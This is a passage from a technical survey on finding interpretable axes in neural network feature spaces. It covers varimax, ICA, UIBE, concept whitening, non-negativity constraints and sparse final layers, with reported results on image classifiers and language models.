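Varimax and ICA can give different results when the sources are uniform, meaning that they take every value in a range equally often. After whitening, the mean square on every axis is one, so the second term of V is constant and varimax maximises the total excess kurtosis. For uniform sources that total is highest at 45 degrees, the worst possible choice. ICA can look for a departure from the Gaussian in either direction, so it would still choose 0 degrees. A search for sparse axes may therefore miss factors such as the size of an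 object or the brightness of a scene, which take some value in every image and are rarely near zero.

The right axes differ far more from arbitrary ones in high dimensions. The excess kurtosis of a mixture with weights a_i is κ Σ a_i⁴, which averages about 0.018 for a random direction among 512 Laplace sources, compared with 3 for a single source. This is also why any method that uses the shape of the data at all can easily beat a random basis.

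The fourth power gives enormous weight to a few extreme values, so practical versions of ICA often use a function that grows more slowly. *ICA Lens* (Liu and Han, 2026) uses log cosh, which grows linearly for large values. The average of log cosh is about 0.34 for a Laplace source and 0.37 for a Gaussian, both with variance one, and the algorithm searches for coordinates whose average log cosh is far from the Gaussian value.

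ICA is not purely a rotation of the original features, because its whitening step also stretches them. This preserves the predictions but changes lengths and angles. Whitening also gives every direction the same variance, including directions that barely varied before and directions in the null space of the class weights. Neither ICA nor varimax uses information about whether an axis influences the classifier.

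### A search for concept detectors without labels

Unsupervised Interpretable Basis Extraction (UIBE), a 2023 method, applies the idea to image classifiers. It searches for a basis whose vectors act as the kind of detector that Network Dissection tests for. *Concept Basis Extraction for Latent Space Interpretation of Image Classifiers* (Doumanoglou, Zarpalas and Driessens) summarises the method and adds a term that ties it to the classifier's predictions.

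The last convolutional layer of an image network produces a grid of feature vectors, one for each patch of the picture. UIBE builds on the observation that a patch usually shows only one or a few of the many things that could appear. If the network has separated these things, a patch should activate only a few axes of the right basis. In ResNet18, a small residual network, the final linear layer reads the average of the patch vectors. Averaging commutes with rotation, so a basis found on patches is also a basis for the features the classifier reads. Sparsity carries over less well, because an image with sky, grass, a fence and a horse may have one active axis per patch but many after averaging.

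UIBE uses as many directions w_i as the space has dimensions and forces them to be orthonormal, meaning that they have length one and meet at right angles. Each direction comes with a threshold b_i and a width M_i, which together make it a detector. For a patch with features x_p, the detector's confidence is

y_p,i = σ((w_i·x_p − b_i) / M_i),

where σ is the sigmoid function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. A confidence above 0.5 means that the detector accepts the patch. After standardising all the projections, UIBE needs only one shared threshold and one shared width. The search begins at the native axes and follows the gradient of four losses.

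The sparsity loss divides each detector's confidence for a patch by the sum of all the confidences for that patch, then takes the entropy of the resulting proportions, −Σᵢ q_p,i log₂ q_p,i. With 512 detectors, the entropy is 9 bits if all the confidences are equal and 0 if only one is nonzero. Without this term, a patch could activate any number of detectors.

However, entropy depends only on the proportions between confidences. Multiplying all the confidences for a patch by 0.35 leaves the entropy unchanged, although the most confident detector may drop from 0.95 to 0.33 and reject the patch. A basis could therefore look perfectly sparse even if no detector accepted any patch. The maximum activation loss, −Σ q log₂ y, rules this out because it rises by about 1.5 bits when the confidences are scaled by 0.35. Since y equals q times the sum of the confidences, the loss is the entropy minus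 the logarithm of that sum. It is zero when one detector is fully confident, but also when ten are, so it cannot replace the sparsity loss.

Neither loss penalises a basis in which one detector responds to every patch and the other 511 respond to none. The inactive classifier loss penalises any detector whose average confidence over all patches falls below a minimum share. Each confidence is raised to the power 2.5 before averaging, which reduces the contribution of uncertain responses. In the main experiments, the minimum shares of the 512 detectors added up to 0.7, so each detector had to account for at least about 0.14 percent of the patches.

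The maximum margin loss, 1/M, penalises narrow sigmoids. A very narrow sigmoid is close to a step function and turns almost any projection into a confident yes or no, so the search could satisfy the other losses without finding directions that separate anything. The penalty favours directions with a wide gap between the patches a detector accepts and those it rejects.

In ablations on ResNet18 and VGG16, removing the inactive classifier loss reduced the axes' total overlap with labelled concepts to well below that of the native axes. The loss may well have the side effect of splitting a common concept, such as sky, across several axes. If each patch activates one detector and the minimum shares add up to 0.9, only a tenth of the patches can be distributed unevenly among the detectors.

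### What the search found

The evaluation labels each axis with a concept, as Network Dissection does, using the training half of the Broden images, then scores the axis by its overlap (IoU) with that concept on held-out images. Two numbers summarise the basis. S₁ is the sum of the overlaps across all axes, which equals the number of axes whose overlap exceeds a threshold, integrated over thresholds from 0 to 1. S₂ counts distinct concepts instead of axes, so it sums only the best overlap for each concept assigned to at least one axis.

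Doumanoglou and colleagues report both scores for three networks, one trained on scenes, one on ImageNet objects, and one on short videos of actions. The average overlap column shows S₁ divided by the number of axes, which is 512 for the first two networks and 2,048 for ResNet50.

| Network and training data | Basis | S₁ | Average overlap per axis | S₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, Places365 | Native | 35.52 | 0.069 | 18.26 |
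| | UIBE | 60.93 | 0.119 | 28.39 |
| | UIBE with classifier loss | 69.43 | 0.136 | 31.53 |
| VGG16, ImageNet | Native | 34.72 | 0.068 | 11.86 |
| | UIBE | 47.58 | 0.093 | 11.69 |
| | UIBE with classifier loss | 48.96 | 0.096 | 12.11 |
| ResNet50, Moments in Time | Native | 90.82 | 0.044 | 16.24 |
| | UIBE | 124.73 | 0.061 | 18.47 |
| | UIBE with classifier loss | 131.73 | 0.064 | 26.94 |

UIBE raised S₁ by 72 percent on ResNet18 and by 37 percent on both ResNet50 and VGG16. S₂ rose by 55 percent on ResNet18 and 14 percent on ResNet50, and fell slightly on VGG16. UIBE also improved on the native axes of AlexNet and GoogLeNet in its original tests. So a label-free search can find axes that match named concepts more closely than the native ones, but the size of the gain depends heavily on the network.

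Part of the gain, however, may come from the choice of thresholds rather than from rotation. The thresholds for the native axes came from Network Dissection's rule, which keeps the active regions small and so limits the possible IoU. UIBE learned its thresholds, and a lower threshold could raise the score even along the same axis. Testing the native axes with learned thresholds would separate the two effects, but the comparison does not include this test.

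The older count of detectors gives some idea of how large this problem is. Doumanoglou and colleagues also report, for two of the networks, how many different concepts have a detector with an IoU above 0.04. Summed over the categories, their figures give 201 concepts for both the native axes and UIBE on ResNet18, and 197 for the native axes and 203 for UIBE on ResNet50. UIBE therefore hardly changed this count, which fell 80 percent under a random rotation of AlexNet, even though it improved the average overlap. It did change which concepts had detectors, gaining at least 16 and losing as many on ResNet18, and gaining at least 21 and losing at least 15 on ResNet50. The nearly constant totals fit Khosla and colleagues' reported finding that the native axes of convolutional networks lie close to the best rotation.

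### Adding the classifier's output to the search

UIBE is based only on how the features cluster, so it can find axes that the classifier does not use. To prevent this, Doumanoglou and colleagues add a fifth loss. They move each patch's features back along the direction of every detector that accepts the patch, by the distance the features lie beyond that detector's threshold, so that the patch no longer activates any detector. They then run the rest of the network on the image's altered features, and the loss favours bases that make the prediction as uncertain as possible. They expect that a classifier that recognises a park by its trees and benches should become uncertain once these are removed.

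The new term improved both scores on all three networks. The largest gain was in S₂ on ResNet50, which rose by 45.8 percent over UIBE.

| Distinct concepts with a detector | Native | UIBE | UIBE with classifier loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, scenes | 121 | 110 | 135 |
| ResNet18, all other categories | 80 | 91 | 86 |
| ResNet50, actions | 86 | 73 | 120 |
| ResNet50, all other categories | 111 | 130 | 130 |

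ResNet18 had learned to classify scenes and ResNet50 to classify actions. In each network, the classifier loss added concepts of the kind the network had learned to predict, but produced no net gain in other categories. Doumanoglou and colleagues take this as a sign that the basis fits the network's task, which is plausible. But an axis for "kitchen" in a network that outputs "kitchen" is close to a class detector and explains little about how the network recognises a kitchen. UIBE without the classifier loss reduced the number of scene and action concepts and added objects, parts and materials, which are more useful for an explanation.

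The search also relied partly on labels, despite its name. Doumanoglou and colleagues tuned the loss weights on ResNet18 and VGG16 by trying many settings and keeping those with the best S₂, which requires labelled concepts. They then used the ResNet18 settings on ResNet50 without further tuning, so the gain on ResNet50 is the best evidence that the method works on unlabelled data. On VGG16, even with settings chosen to maximise S₂, the new basis scored 12.11, only slightly above the 11.86 of the native axes.

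The basis can also be built directly from labels. Interpretable Basis Decomposition (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2018) trains a linear classifier for each labelled concept and takes the direction perpendicular to its decision boundary. For the objects and parts in Broden, this gives 660 directions in the 512-dimensional spaces of ResNet18 and VGG16, where a basis would have only 512. Since every direction has its own concept, S₁ and S₂ are equal.

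UIBE scored much higher than these supervised directions on S₁ and clearly lower on S₂, where the gap was wider on ResNet18. UIBE often assigns several axes to one concept, which raises S₁ but leaves fewer axes for other concepts. Even the native axes beat the supervised directions on S₁ on one of the two networks, so S₁ is a poor measure of how many concepts a basis covers. Labels work better for checking whether a network represents a known concept, such as bicycles. A search without labels is useful when nobody knows in advance which concepts to look for, or when one name covers several things that the network treats differently.

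### Do meaningful directions meet at right angles?

A search over rotations assumes that the directions it is looking for are orthogonal. The argument for this in UIBE is that the directions of two independent concepts must be at right angles to keep one concept from affecting the other. Suppose that "car" and "red" are independent. If their directions met at less than 90 degrees, moving a feature vector towards "car" would also move it towards "red", and some cars would count as red merely for being cars. If the angle were above 90 degrees, moving towards "car" would move the vector away from "red", and some red cars would not count as red.

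A large set of directions can't all be much more than 90 degrees apart, even though a wider angle would seem natural for concepts that exclude each other, such as "car" and "tree". When 512 directions are spread as far apart as possible, the angle between each pair has a cosine of −1/511, which is 90.1 degrees. Numerical experiments in the UIBE paper gave the same result. When sets of more than 64 vectors were pushed as far apart as possible, they ended up close to orthogonal.

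They concede that the argument fails for concepts that tend to occur together. An image patch that shows a car door also shows part of a car, so the directions for "door" and "car" should be less than 90 degrees apart. An orthogonal basis, whose directions are all at right angles, can't represent them this way. This is a serious limitation, because most things in a photograph are parts of other things, and explanations of a classifier often describe how it recognizes a whole from its parts.

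The argument about independent concepts also has a weak point, because the correlation between two coordinates depends on the data's covariance as well as on the angle between the axes. For example, if the coordinates along two native axes are uncorrelated and have variances 4 and 1, then the coordinates along two perpendicular axes at 45 degrees to them have a correlation of −0.6. Perpendicular axes are guaranteed to give uncorrelated coordinates only after whitening, which ICA performs and UIBE does not. UIBE standardises each projection separately, which changes the scales but not the correlations.

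The UIBE paper measured the angles between the 660 supervised directions, which had not been constrained to be orthogonal. The average was 85.7 degrees for ResNet18 and 88.2 for VGG16, with standard deviations of 3.8 and 2.8 degrees, and the paper took this as support for its orthogonality assumption. But random directions in 512 dimensions also meet at 90 degrees on average, with a standard deviation of about 2.5, so unrelated directions would be nearly orthogonal too. The departures from orthogonality are more informative. On ResNet18 the average is more than four degrees below a right angle, and the closest pair meets at 45.5 degrees. A rotation keeps the basis vectors at right angles, so it cannot match concept directions that lie closer together than that.

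The 2024 extension keeps the orthonormal basis. *Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence* (Doumanoglou, 2025), a later paper in the same line of work, gives each concept two directions. The network adds the concept to a feature vector along the encoding direction, and projecting the vector onto the decoding direction measures how much of the concept it contains.

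Encoding and decoding directions can differ when features overlap. Suppose the encoding directions for "car" and "car door" are (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), about 53 degrees apart. A patch with two units of car and one of door then has the features (2.6, 0.8). The dot product with the encoding direction of "car" is 2.6, which is too high because the door also contributes. The dot product with (1, −0.75), which is perpendicular to the door's encoding direction, is exactly 2. In a complete orthonormal basis the encoding and decoding directions coincide, so a single rotation determines both. Estimating them separately removes this constraint. Doumanoglou finds the decoding directions by clustering features by direction, then estimates the encoding directions statistically. The method recovered the true pairs of directions on synthetic data where they were known.

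### Rotations in language models

Research on language models has mostly turned to sparse autoencoders (SAEs), small networks that describe each activation with a few directions from a dictionary much larger than the number of dimensions. Liu and Han ask how much of what an SAE finds can also be found with ICA, which learns at most as many directions as there are dimensions. They are motivated partly by the data and computation SAEs require. They note that Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs for Google's Gemma models, used 4 to 16 billion training tokens per SAE and more than a fifth of the computation used to train GPT-3.

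Liu and Han fitted ICA separately to each layer of GPT-2 Small, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen 3.5 2B Base, with one million activations per residual-stream layer. On GPT-2, the standard algorithm met the strict convergence test in only two of twelve layers, partly because some tokens have extremely long activation vectors. Liu and Han therefore scaled every activation to length one before whitening, and accepted a layer once 95 percent of its components had stopped moving. With both changes, ten layers passed. If a layer still failed, they halved the number of components and tried again, so that layer no longer got a full basis. The components that were still moving in an accepted layer deserve some caution, because their directions depend on when the algorithm stopped.

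The fitted ICA components were much less Gaussian than random directions, and also less Gaussian than the directions in public SAEs. The SAE directions were themselves far from Gaussian, although SAEs are trained for sparse reconstruction rather than for non-Gaussianity. The two methods thus seem to find some of the same structure, and many ICA components point along SAE directions. Others have no close counterpart among the SAE features. An ICA component often responds across a whole set of tokens related to a concept, whereas SAE features more often respond to isolated tokens.

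Liu and Han tested usefulness with SAEBench, a set of standard evaluations for SAEs. Sparse probing measures how well a concept can be detected from only a few components. On this test, ICA was competitive with the public SAEs and consistently beat principal component analysis, which selects its axes by variance. Targeted probe perturbation changes a few components and checks whether the effect stays confined to the intended concept. ICA did better than the public SAEs on this test when the number of changed components was small or medium. A large dictionary can spread one concept over several features, which would put it at a disadvantage when the test allows few changes.

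The improvement over principal components is the most relevant result for choosing a rotation. Neither method uses labels, and both find at most as many axes as there are dimensions, so the number of axes cannot explain the difference. Darbinyan and colleagues found that the leading principal components of an image classifier's features still mixed bird and background. Variance along an axis seems to be a poor guide to its meaning, and the shape of the distribution a better one.

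Non-Gaussianity may also be a biased guide to interpretability. Liu and Han measured how much preceding text it takes to activate a component, and found that the least Gaussian components tend to take the least. These components respond to a particular word or short phrase, so a person can name them after looking at a few examples. People may therefore rate non-Gaussian axes as interpretable partly because the simplest features are both the most selective and the easiest to recognise.

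Varimax has been used again in a more limited role, to clean up a few features already isolated using labels. *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition* (Modell, 2026) studied how Llama 2-7b represents time and place. For time, it used the names of 29,503 songs, films and books from 1950 to 2020. An ordinary linear probe would predict the release year from the activations. Modell's probe instead finds smooth functions of the year that a linear readout can predict well, each uncorrelated with those before it. A second probe does the same for the coordinates of 17,381 places in the United States.

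As with a classifier's features, rotating these functions together with the directions that encode them leaves the fitted representation unchanged, so their individual shapes mean little. Modell applied varimax to the first five functions of time and the first 32 functions of place. After the rotation, many of the functions of place were each large only within one state, and the functions of time approximately separated the decades.

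The result shows that a linear readout can recover this information from the model's activations. It is weaker evidence that the model has a unit of meaning for each decade. Five smooth functions on a 70-year line can usually be combined into bumps roughly 12 to 14 years wide, whatever the source of the functions, and varimax is designed to find such combinations. With more functions, the bumps would probably be narrower. Modell also steered the model's answers about release dates by adding vectors along the curve that represents time, which is good evidence that the model uses the curve. But rotating the functions does not change the curve, so the steering is not evidence for the varimax axes over any others.

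### Sparse connections instead of sparse activations

All these criteria are based on the activations in one layer, but a proposal on an online forum uses the connections between layers. It measures them with the Jacobian, a table of how strongly each output of a layer responds to a small change in each input. The method rotates the activations on both sides of the layer until most entries in this table are close to zero, so that each rotated coordinate affects only a few coordinates in the next layer. It writes each rotation as the exponential of B − Bᵀ, where B is any square matrix, so that it remains a rotation during gradient descent.

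On a small network for handwritten digits, the search changed the middle layer drastically but could not improve the first and last layers. At the last layer it returned the identity matrix, which leaves every axis unchanged, as one would expect if the network's outputs, one per digit, already form the natural axes. This was a single informal experiment. Other participants pointed out that a Jacobian computed at one input may not be sparse at another, and suggested looking for a rotation that works for many inputs. They also proposed a stronger test: the best axes for the outputs of one layer should match the best axes for the inputs of the next.

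For the final linear layer, the Jacobian is the matrix of class weights, which is the same for every input, so a sparse Jacobian means a sparse decision layer. But a rotation can make this layer sparse too easily. It can align the first axis with the weight vector of class 1, put the weight vector of class 2 in the plane of the first two axes, and so on. Class 1 then uses one feature, class 2 at most two, and class 10 at most ten. With 512 features and ten classes, this reduces the number of non-zero weights from as many as 5,120 to at most 55 without changing the classifier's predictions. The construction works for any weight matrix, even a random one, and doesn't use the data. The axes depend on the order of the classes, which is arbitrary.

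## The view that the basis must be fixed during training

A search after training can only choose among rotations of the features that training produced. If no rotation separates "door" from "car", the search will fail however good its criterion is. Researchers who hold the third view trace the problem to a training objective that doesn't depend on the basis, and they argue for changing the objective so that it does.

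When the basis is fixed during training, the explanation describes a retrained network. This helps someone who is building a classifier but not someone who has to audit an existing one. The retrained network can also be less accurate than the original.

### Turning axes towards named concepts

The most direct method is to assign each concept an axis during training. Chen, Bei and Rudin (2020) developed this method in *Concept Whitening for Interpretable Image Recognition* because they doubted that researchers can safely fit concept directions to an ordinary trained network. If all the feature vectors lie far from the origin, the directions towards "bed" and "airplane" both point towards the data. Even when the vectors are centred, their distribution may be so elongated that two unrelated concepts have similar directions.

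Their module takes the place of a batch normalisation layer, a standard step that gives every channel mean zero and variance one but leaves the channels correlated. For a feature vector z, the module computes

Qᵀ W (z − μ),

where μ is the mean of the features, Q is an orthogonal matrix, and W is a whitening matrix, meaning that WᵀW is the inverse of the features' covariance matrix. As in ICA, whitening leaves the choice of rotation open. Chen and colleagues make that choice with labelled examples: they pick k concepts, collect pictures of each, and look for the Q whose first k columns maximise

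Σ_j q_j·m_j,

where m_j is the average whitened feature vector of the pictures of concept j. (In a convolutional layer, they first reduce each channel's map to one number by max-pooling and averaging it.)

Training alternates between two tasks. On ordinary batches, gradient descent on the classification loss changes the network's weights and leaves Q alone. After every 20 batches, the concept pictures go through the network and only Q changes. A plain gradient step would spoil the orthogonality of Q, so the update is

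Q ← (I + (η/2)A)⁻¹ (I − (η/2)A) Q, with A = GQᵀ − QGᵀ,

where G is the gradient and η the step size. A is skew-symmetric, so the factor in front of Q is a rotation of the kind that Bento and Seabra build, and Q stays orthogonal.

The concept objective involves only k axes, one per concept. With seven concepts in a 512-dimensional space, rotating the other 505 axes among themselves leaves the objective unchanged. Those rotations have 127,260 of the original 130,816 free parameters, so the objective fixes less than 3 percent of the total. Concept whitening gives a few axes meanings chosen in advance and leaves the rest uninterpreted.

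### Testing the whitened axes

Chen and colleagues took networks already trained on Places365, replaced one layer with the new module and trained for one more epoch. For the concepts, they cropped labelled objects from photographs in the MS COCO dataset. At this scale, the constraint barely changed top-1 accuracy. Averaged over five runs with three random concepts each, accuracy fell from 54.5 to 53.9 percent for ResNet18 and from 53.6 to 53.3 percent for VGG16, and rose by 0.2 points for both ResNet50 and DenseNet161.

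One test of whether the module separates concepts divides the average cosine similarity between pictures of different concepts by the average among pictures of the same concept. In ResNet18 with seven concepts, this ratio fell from 0.94 to 0.35. It fell only to 0.85 in an ordinary network with an extra loss that trained some of its features to classify the seven concepts, so a network can tell concepts apart without representing them at right angles. Multiplying by Q is a rotation, which preserves every cosine, so it cannot have changed these ratios. They are therefore evidence about the effect of whitening, not about whether the concepts lie on the axes.

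Chen and colleagues also tested the axes themselves. For each of 14 concepts, they measured how reliably the assigned axis ranks pictures of that concept above pictures of the other 79 labelled objects. The score is the AUC, the probability that a random picture of the concept activates the axis more than a random picture of another object. The whitened axes generally scored higher than the best single unit of an ordinary network, and higher than linear classifiers trained to detect the concept in an ordinary network's features. The comparison with the linear classifiers isn't quite fair, because they were trained to tell cropped objects from random Places365 scenes, while the test involved telling one cropped object from another.

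The classifier also uses these axes. When Chen and colleagues shuffled the values on the "airplane" axis across images, the loss for the class "airfield" rose, while the loss for "bedroom" barely changed. UIBE needed an extra loss term to look for axes with this property.

An axis may still not mean what its label suggests. When Chen and colleagues put the module in the second layer, the images that most activated the "airplane" axis showed white or grey objects on a blue background, and those for the "bed" axis had warm colours. A layer that early cannot represent an airplane, so the search for Q found the closest property available. Chen and colleagues see this as a way to discover the simple features from which a network builds a concept. It also means that the images on each axis have to be checked before its name can be trusted.

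Chen and colleagues themselves raise the most serious objection, which is that decorrelated axes may not suit concepts that occur together, such as "airplane" and "sky". Suppose the average whitened vectors of these two concepts have equal length and lie 60 degrees apart. The best pair of perpendicular axes then lies 15 degrees outside them on either side. An average picture of sky activates the "airplane" axis about a quarter as strongly as the "sky" axis. Chen and colleagues suggest grouping the axes by general topic and decorrelating the groups from one another, while allowing correlation within each group. Someone would have to decide beforehand which concepts belong together.

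### Why non-negative features resist rotation

Requiring features to be non-negative constrains the basis without labelled concepts. Wang and colleagues apply this constraint to contrastive learning, a way to train a network without labels. The network is trained to give similar features to two altered versions of the same picture, for example with different crops and colours, and dissimilar features to versions of different pictures. The loss depends on the features only through dot products f(x)·f(x′), which don't change when all the features are rotated, so contrastive learning has the same rotational freedom as a classifier. Wang and colleagues remove this freedom by putting a ReLU on the network's output, so that no feature can be negative.

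If two pictures have features (1, 0) and (0, 1), a rotation by an angle θ sends them to (cos θ, sin θ) and (−sin θ, cos θ). A small positive θ gives the second vector a negative entry, and a small negative θ does the same to the first. Larger angles also produce negative entries. The only orthogonal transformation that keeps both vectors non-negative, other than the identity, is the one that swaps them.

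Points inside the quadrant allow much more rotation. The vectors (2, 1) and (1, 2) each lie 26.6 degrees from the nearest axis, so rotating both by up to 26.6 degrees in either direction keeps them in the quadrant. Rotating them 26.6 degrees clockwise gives (2.24, 0) and (1.79, 1.34), which have the same dot product as the original vectors, 4. Non-negativity therefore fixes the basis only if some of the data lie on the axes.

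Wang and colleagues close this gap with an assumption about the data. They suppose that pictures belong to hidden groups, called latent classes, such as particular types of car, and that the two versions of a picture are independent draws from one group. With as many features as groups, one best solution is

φ_c(x) = P(c|x) / √P(c),

so that feature c is the probability that picture x belongs to group c, divided by the square root of how common the group is. They then assume that each group has at least one picture that belongs to it alone, with P(c|x) = 1. Under these conditions, they prove that φ is the only best solution, apart from the order of the features.

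The proof uses a version of the contrastive loss that measures how far the features' dot products are from a table of how often two pictures occur as a pair. The solution φ matches the table exactly. Any other exact solution has the same dot products, so it must be φ multiplied by an orthogonal matrix T. For a picture that belongs only to group c, φ has a single non-zero entry, and multiplying by T gives a positive multiple of row c of T. The new features must be non-negative, so row c must be too. Every group has such a picture, so all of T is non-negative. Any two rows of an orthogonal matrix have a dot product of zero, so two non-negative rows can't both have non-zero entries in the same column. T has as many columns as rows, so each row has exactly one non-zero entry, and T can only reorder the features.

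The assumption holds only roughly in trained networks. Wang and colleagues found that about 70 percent of CIFAR-10 images activated fewer than 20 features. No image activated exactly one feature, and the 16 sparsest images activated two each.

The theorem also limits the axes to representing group membership, which suits types of car but not the size of an object or the direction of the light. If the groups are the labelled classes, the recovered axes are class detectors. Wang and colleagues tested something close to this case by pairing different CIFAR-10 images of the same class, and found that most of the activity fell on ten features, one for each class.

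### How sparse and how separate the features become

On CIFAR-10, around 90 percent of the non-negative features were zero for a given picture, while ordinary contrastive features were almost never zero. Wang and colleagues also compared non-negativity with an L1 penalty on the features, using the loss from their proof. Non-negativity produced 69.65 percent zeros and 88.6 percent accuracy with a linear classifier, compared with 0.03 percent zeros and 87.2 percent accuracy for the penalty. The difference in zeros is less informative than it looks, because they counted a feature as zero only if it was smaller than 0.00001. A ReLU outputs exact zeros, whereas gradient descent on an L1 penalty tends to leave small values above such a threshold.

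A test on ImageNet-100, a set of 100 ImageNet classes, gives better evidence that the axes themselves have changed. Wang and colleagues trained a linear classifier on only 512 of the 2,048 features. With ordinary features, it hardly mattered which 512 they kept. Accuracy was 66.8 percent with all the features, 66.5 with the most active ones and 66.2 with random ones. With non-negative features, accuracy was 68.9 percent with all of them and with the most active ones, but 64.3 with random ones. This is the expected result if ordinary contrastive learning had no preferred axes and the non-negativity constraint had created some.

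They also estimated how much information each feature carries about the picture beyond what all the other features together provide. Their measure, SEPIN, is the average of the k highest estimates.

| Features averaged (values × 100) | Ordinary | Non-negative |
|---|---|---|
| Top 1 | 0.88 | 7.43 |
| Top 10 | 0.79 | 5.93 |
| Top 100 | 0.69 | 3.87 |
| All | 0.47 | 0.48 |

The top feature scores more than eight times as high with the constraint, but the difference disappears across all features. Subtracting the top 100 from the total leaves 1,948 non-negative features that average about 0.31, compared with 0.46 for their ordinary counterparts. The constraint thus seems to concentrate separate information in a few axes and leave the others more redundant than they would be without it.

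Wang and colleagues used dSprites, a set of artificial images of simple shapes generated from known factors, to test whether each axis corresponds to a known factor, which SEPIN does not measure. The mutual information gap, which compares the two features most informative about each factor, rose from 0.037 to 0.065. Its maximum is 1, so both networks did poorly. They note that the standard image augmentations may not suit this dataset.

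These measurements come from the output of a projector, a small network on top of the main one during contrastive training. For classification, people usually discard the projector and use the layer below it, as Wang and colleagues do in their main accuracy tests. A classifier would therefore not normally use the sparse axes.

### Non-negative cross-entropy

The method extends to ordinary classifiers. Their logits are also dot products, so the classification loss can be treated as a contrastive loss that pairs each image with its class. In non-negative cross-entropy, Wang and colleagues apply a ReLU to both the features and the class weights.

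| ResNet-18 on ImageNet-100, accuracy (%) | Ordinary | Non-negative |
|---|---|---|
| Trained from scratch | 76.1 | 78.6 |
| Fine-tuned | 78.6 | 80.2 |
| Trained from scratch, with projector | 78.4 | 79.2 |
| Fine-tuned, with projector | 81.1 | 82.0 |

In the main text, they test this version for accuracy and training speed, but not for sparse or interpretable axes. Unless the 2.5-point gain in the first row is chance, it must come from the non-negative class weights. The last block of a standard ResNet-18 ends in a ReLU, and the network then averages each channel over the image, so the features are already non-negative and another ReLU does nothing to them. In the last two rows, the constraint does affect the features because a projector can output negative numbers, but the gain is less than one point.

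This also shows that non-negativity alone is not enough to fix a sparse basis. ResNet features are non-negative, but averaging over the image makes zeros rare. The feature vectors therefore lie away from the axes, like (2, 1) and (1, 2), and can be rotated in many ways while staying non-negative.

An ordinary classifier can use wheels as evidence against "jellyfish" by giving them a negative weight. If features and class weights are non-negative, no logit can fall below zero, and a logit reaches zero only if the picture activates none of the features that its class uses. Training lowers the logits of wrong classes, so under this constraint it pushes classes towards using separate features. In the extreme case, this again produces class detectors.

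### Why an L1 penalty depends on the axes

A constraint on the class weights, typically an L1 penalty, can also limit how many features each class uses. Unlike an L2 penalty, an L1 penalty depends on the basis, because a rotation preserves L2 lengths but not L1 lengths. If only the final layer is trained, first on features f and then on rotated features R f, the best weights under an L2 penalty rotate with the features and all predictions stay the same. Ng calls this property rotational invariance. Under an L1 penalty, the best classifier for the rotated features may make different predictions.

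A small example shows the difference, using two uncorrelated features with variance one, a squared-error loss, and best unpenalised weights of (3, 0.5). An L2 penalty of ½‖w‖² halves both weights. An L1 penalty of ‖w‖₁ moves each weight towards zero by 1, stopping at zero. The last column gives the weights learned on rotated features, converted back to the native axes for comparison.

| Penalty | Trained on native axes | Trained on axes rotated by 45°, then turned back |
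|---|---|---|
| None | (3, 0.5) | (3, 0.5) |
| L2 | (1.5, 0.25) | (1.5, 0.25) |
| L1 | (2, 0) | (1.59, 0.5) |

The L1 penalty removes the second feature on the native axes but removes nothing on the rotated axes, and the two resulting classifiers make different predictions.

An L1 penalty can only use existing axes when the features are fixed, but it can also change the axes when the features are trained along with the class weights. The triangular construction for ten classes showed that a rotation can make a few weight vectors sparse regardless of the data. Requiring sparse weights for hundreds of classes or tasks on a small set of shared axes constrains the basis much more, because one basis has to suit them all.

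### Sparse layers on fixed features

Wong, Santurkar and Mądry (2021), in *Leveraging Sparse Linear Layers for Debuggable Deep Networks*, left the features alone and retrained only the final layer. Their penalty, the elastic net, combines both kinds:

λ [ (1 − α) ½‖β‖₂² + α‖β‖₁ ],

where β holds the weights, λ sets the overall strength and α the balance. Lowering λ step by step gives a series of classifiers that runs from no features at all to a dense layer. They picked the sparsest one whose validation accuracy was within 5 percent of the best.

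In a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, using a layer with only 20 to 30 features per class instead of 2,048 lowered accuracy from 74.03 to 72.24 percent. The sparse layer is also easier to summarise. With only the ten largest weights for each class, its accuracy was 69.78 percent, compared with 58.46 for the dense layer. Without those weights, its accuracy fell to 10.84 percent, while the dense layer's was 55.22, so explaining a dense layer by its largest weights leaves out much of what it does.

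Wong and colleagues then tested whether people could predict the classifier's behaviour. They showed online workers five features that the layer uses for an unnamed class, as synthesised pictures that strongly activate each feature, together with the weights. The workers chose which of three images best matched the class. They picked the image to which the network gave the highest probability in 63.0 percent of cases for the sparse layer and 35.6 percent for the dense one, compared with 33.3 percent expected from guessing.

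Both layers use the same features along the same axes, so this gap cannot come from better axes. A person can learn far more about a class from five features if the class uses 20 features than if it uses 2,048. The test shows the benefit of a sparse decision layer, but not whether a typical axis has a clear meaning.

Their study of errors is more relevant to that question. For over 30 percent of the sparse layer's mistakes on ImageNet, setting a single feature to zero corrected the prediction. Workers saw the misclassified image and the synthesised picture of the top feature for the predicted class, without the name of either class. They judged that the feature was present in the image in 70.7 percent of cases, compared with 16.6 percent for a random feature. In 60.1 percent of cases, they found it a better match than the top feature of the true class. So at least some of the native axes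 that cause errors correspond to patterns that people can see.

When Norrenbrock and others applied the method of Wong and colleagues, which leaves the features unchanged, with at most five features per class, accuracy on ImageNet fell by about 18 points to 58.0 percent. This loss led them to train the features as well.

### Five shared features per class

In *Take 5*, Norrenbrock, Rudolph and Rosenhahn (2023) build the SLDD (Sparse Low-Dimensional Decision) model by training an ordinary network, selecting 50 of its features, and fitting a sparse final layer that uses about five of them per class. They then freeze that layer and train the rest of the network further so that it adapts to the sparse layer.

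The first step already includes a loss that depends on the axes. The loss scales each feature's map over the picture to sum to one, then weights it by how active the feature is and how much the predicted class relies on it. At each position, only the largest of these values across the features counts. If two features peak at the same place, only one of the peaks counts, so training favors features that are spread over different parts of the object. Rotating the axes would mix the maps and change which value is largest.

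On CUB-2011, a dataset of photographs of 200 bird species, the dense ResNet50 reached 86.6 percent accuracy. The sparse layer on 50 selected features reached 81.7 percent before the final training step and 84.0 percent after it. With all 2,048 features available, and still about five per class, accuracy rose to 86.5 percent. On ImageNet, five features per class from the full set gave 76.7 percent, slightly more than the dense network's 76.1 percent, but limiting the total to 50 features reduced this to 72.8 percent. So once the features can adapt, a sparse decision layer loses almost no accuracy, and nearly all the loss comes from limiting the total number of features.

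The total is kept small so that classes have to share features. Two hundred classes with five features each need only 1,000 features, so a network with 2,048 could give every class its own set. With 50 features, each one must be shared by 20 bird species on average, or 100 classes on ImageNet, so it cannot just duplicate the label of a single class.

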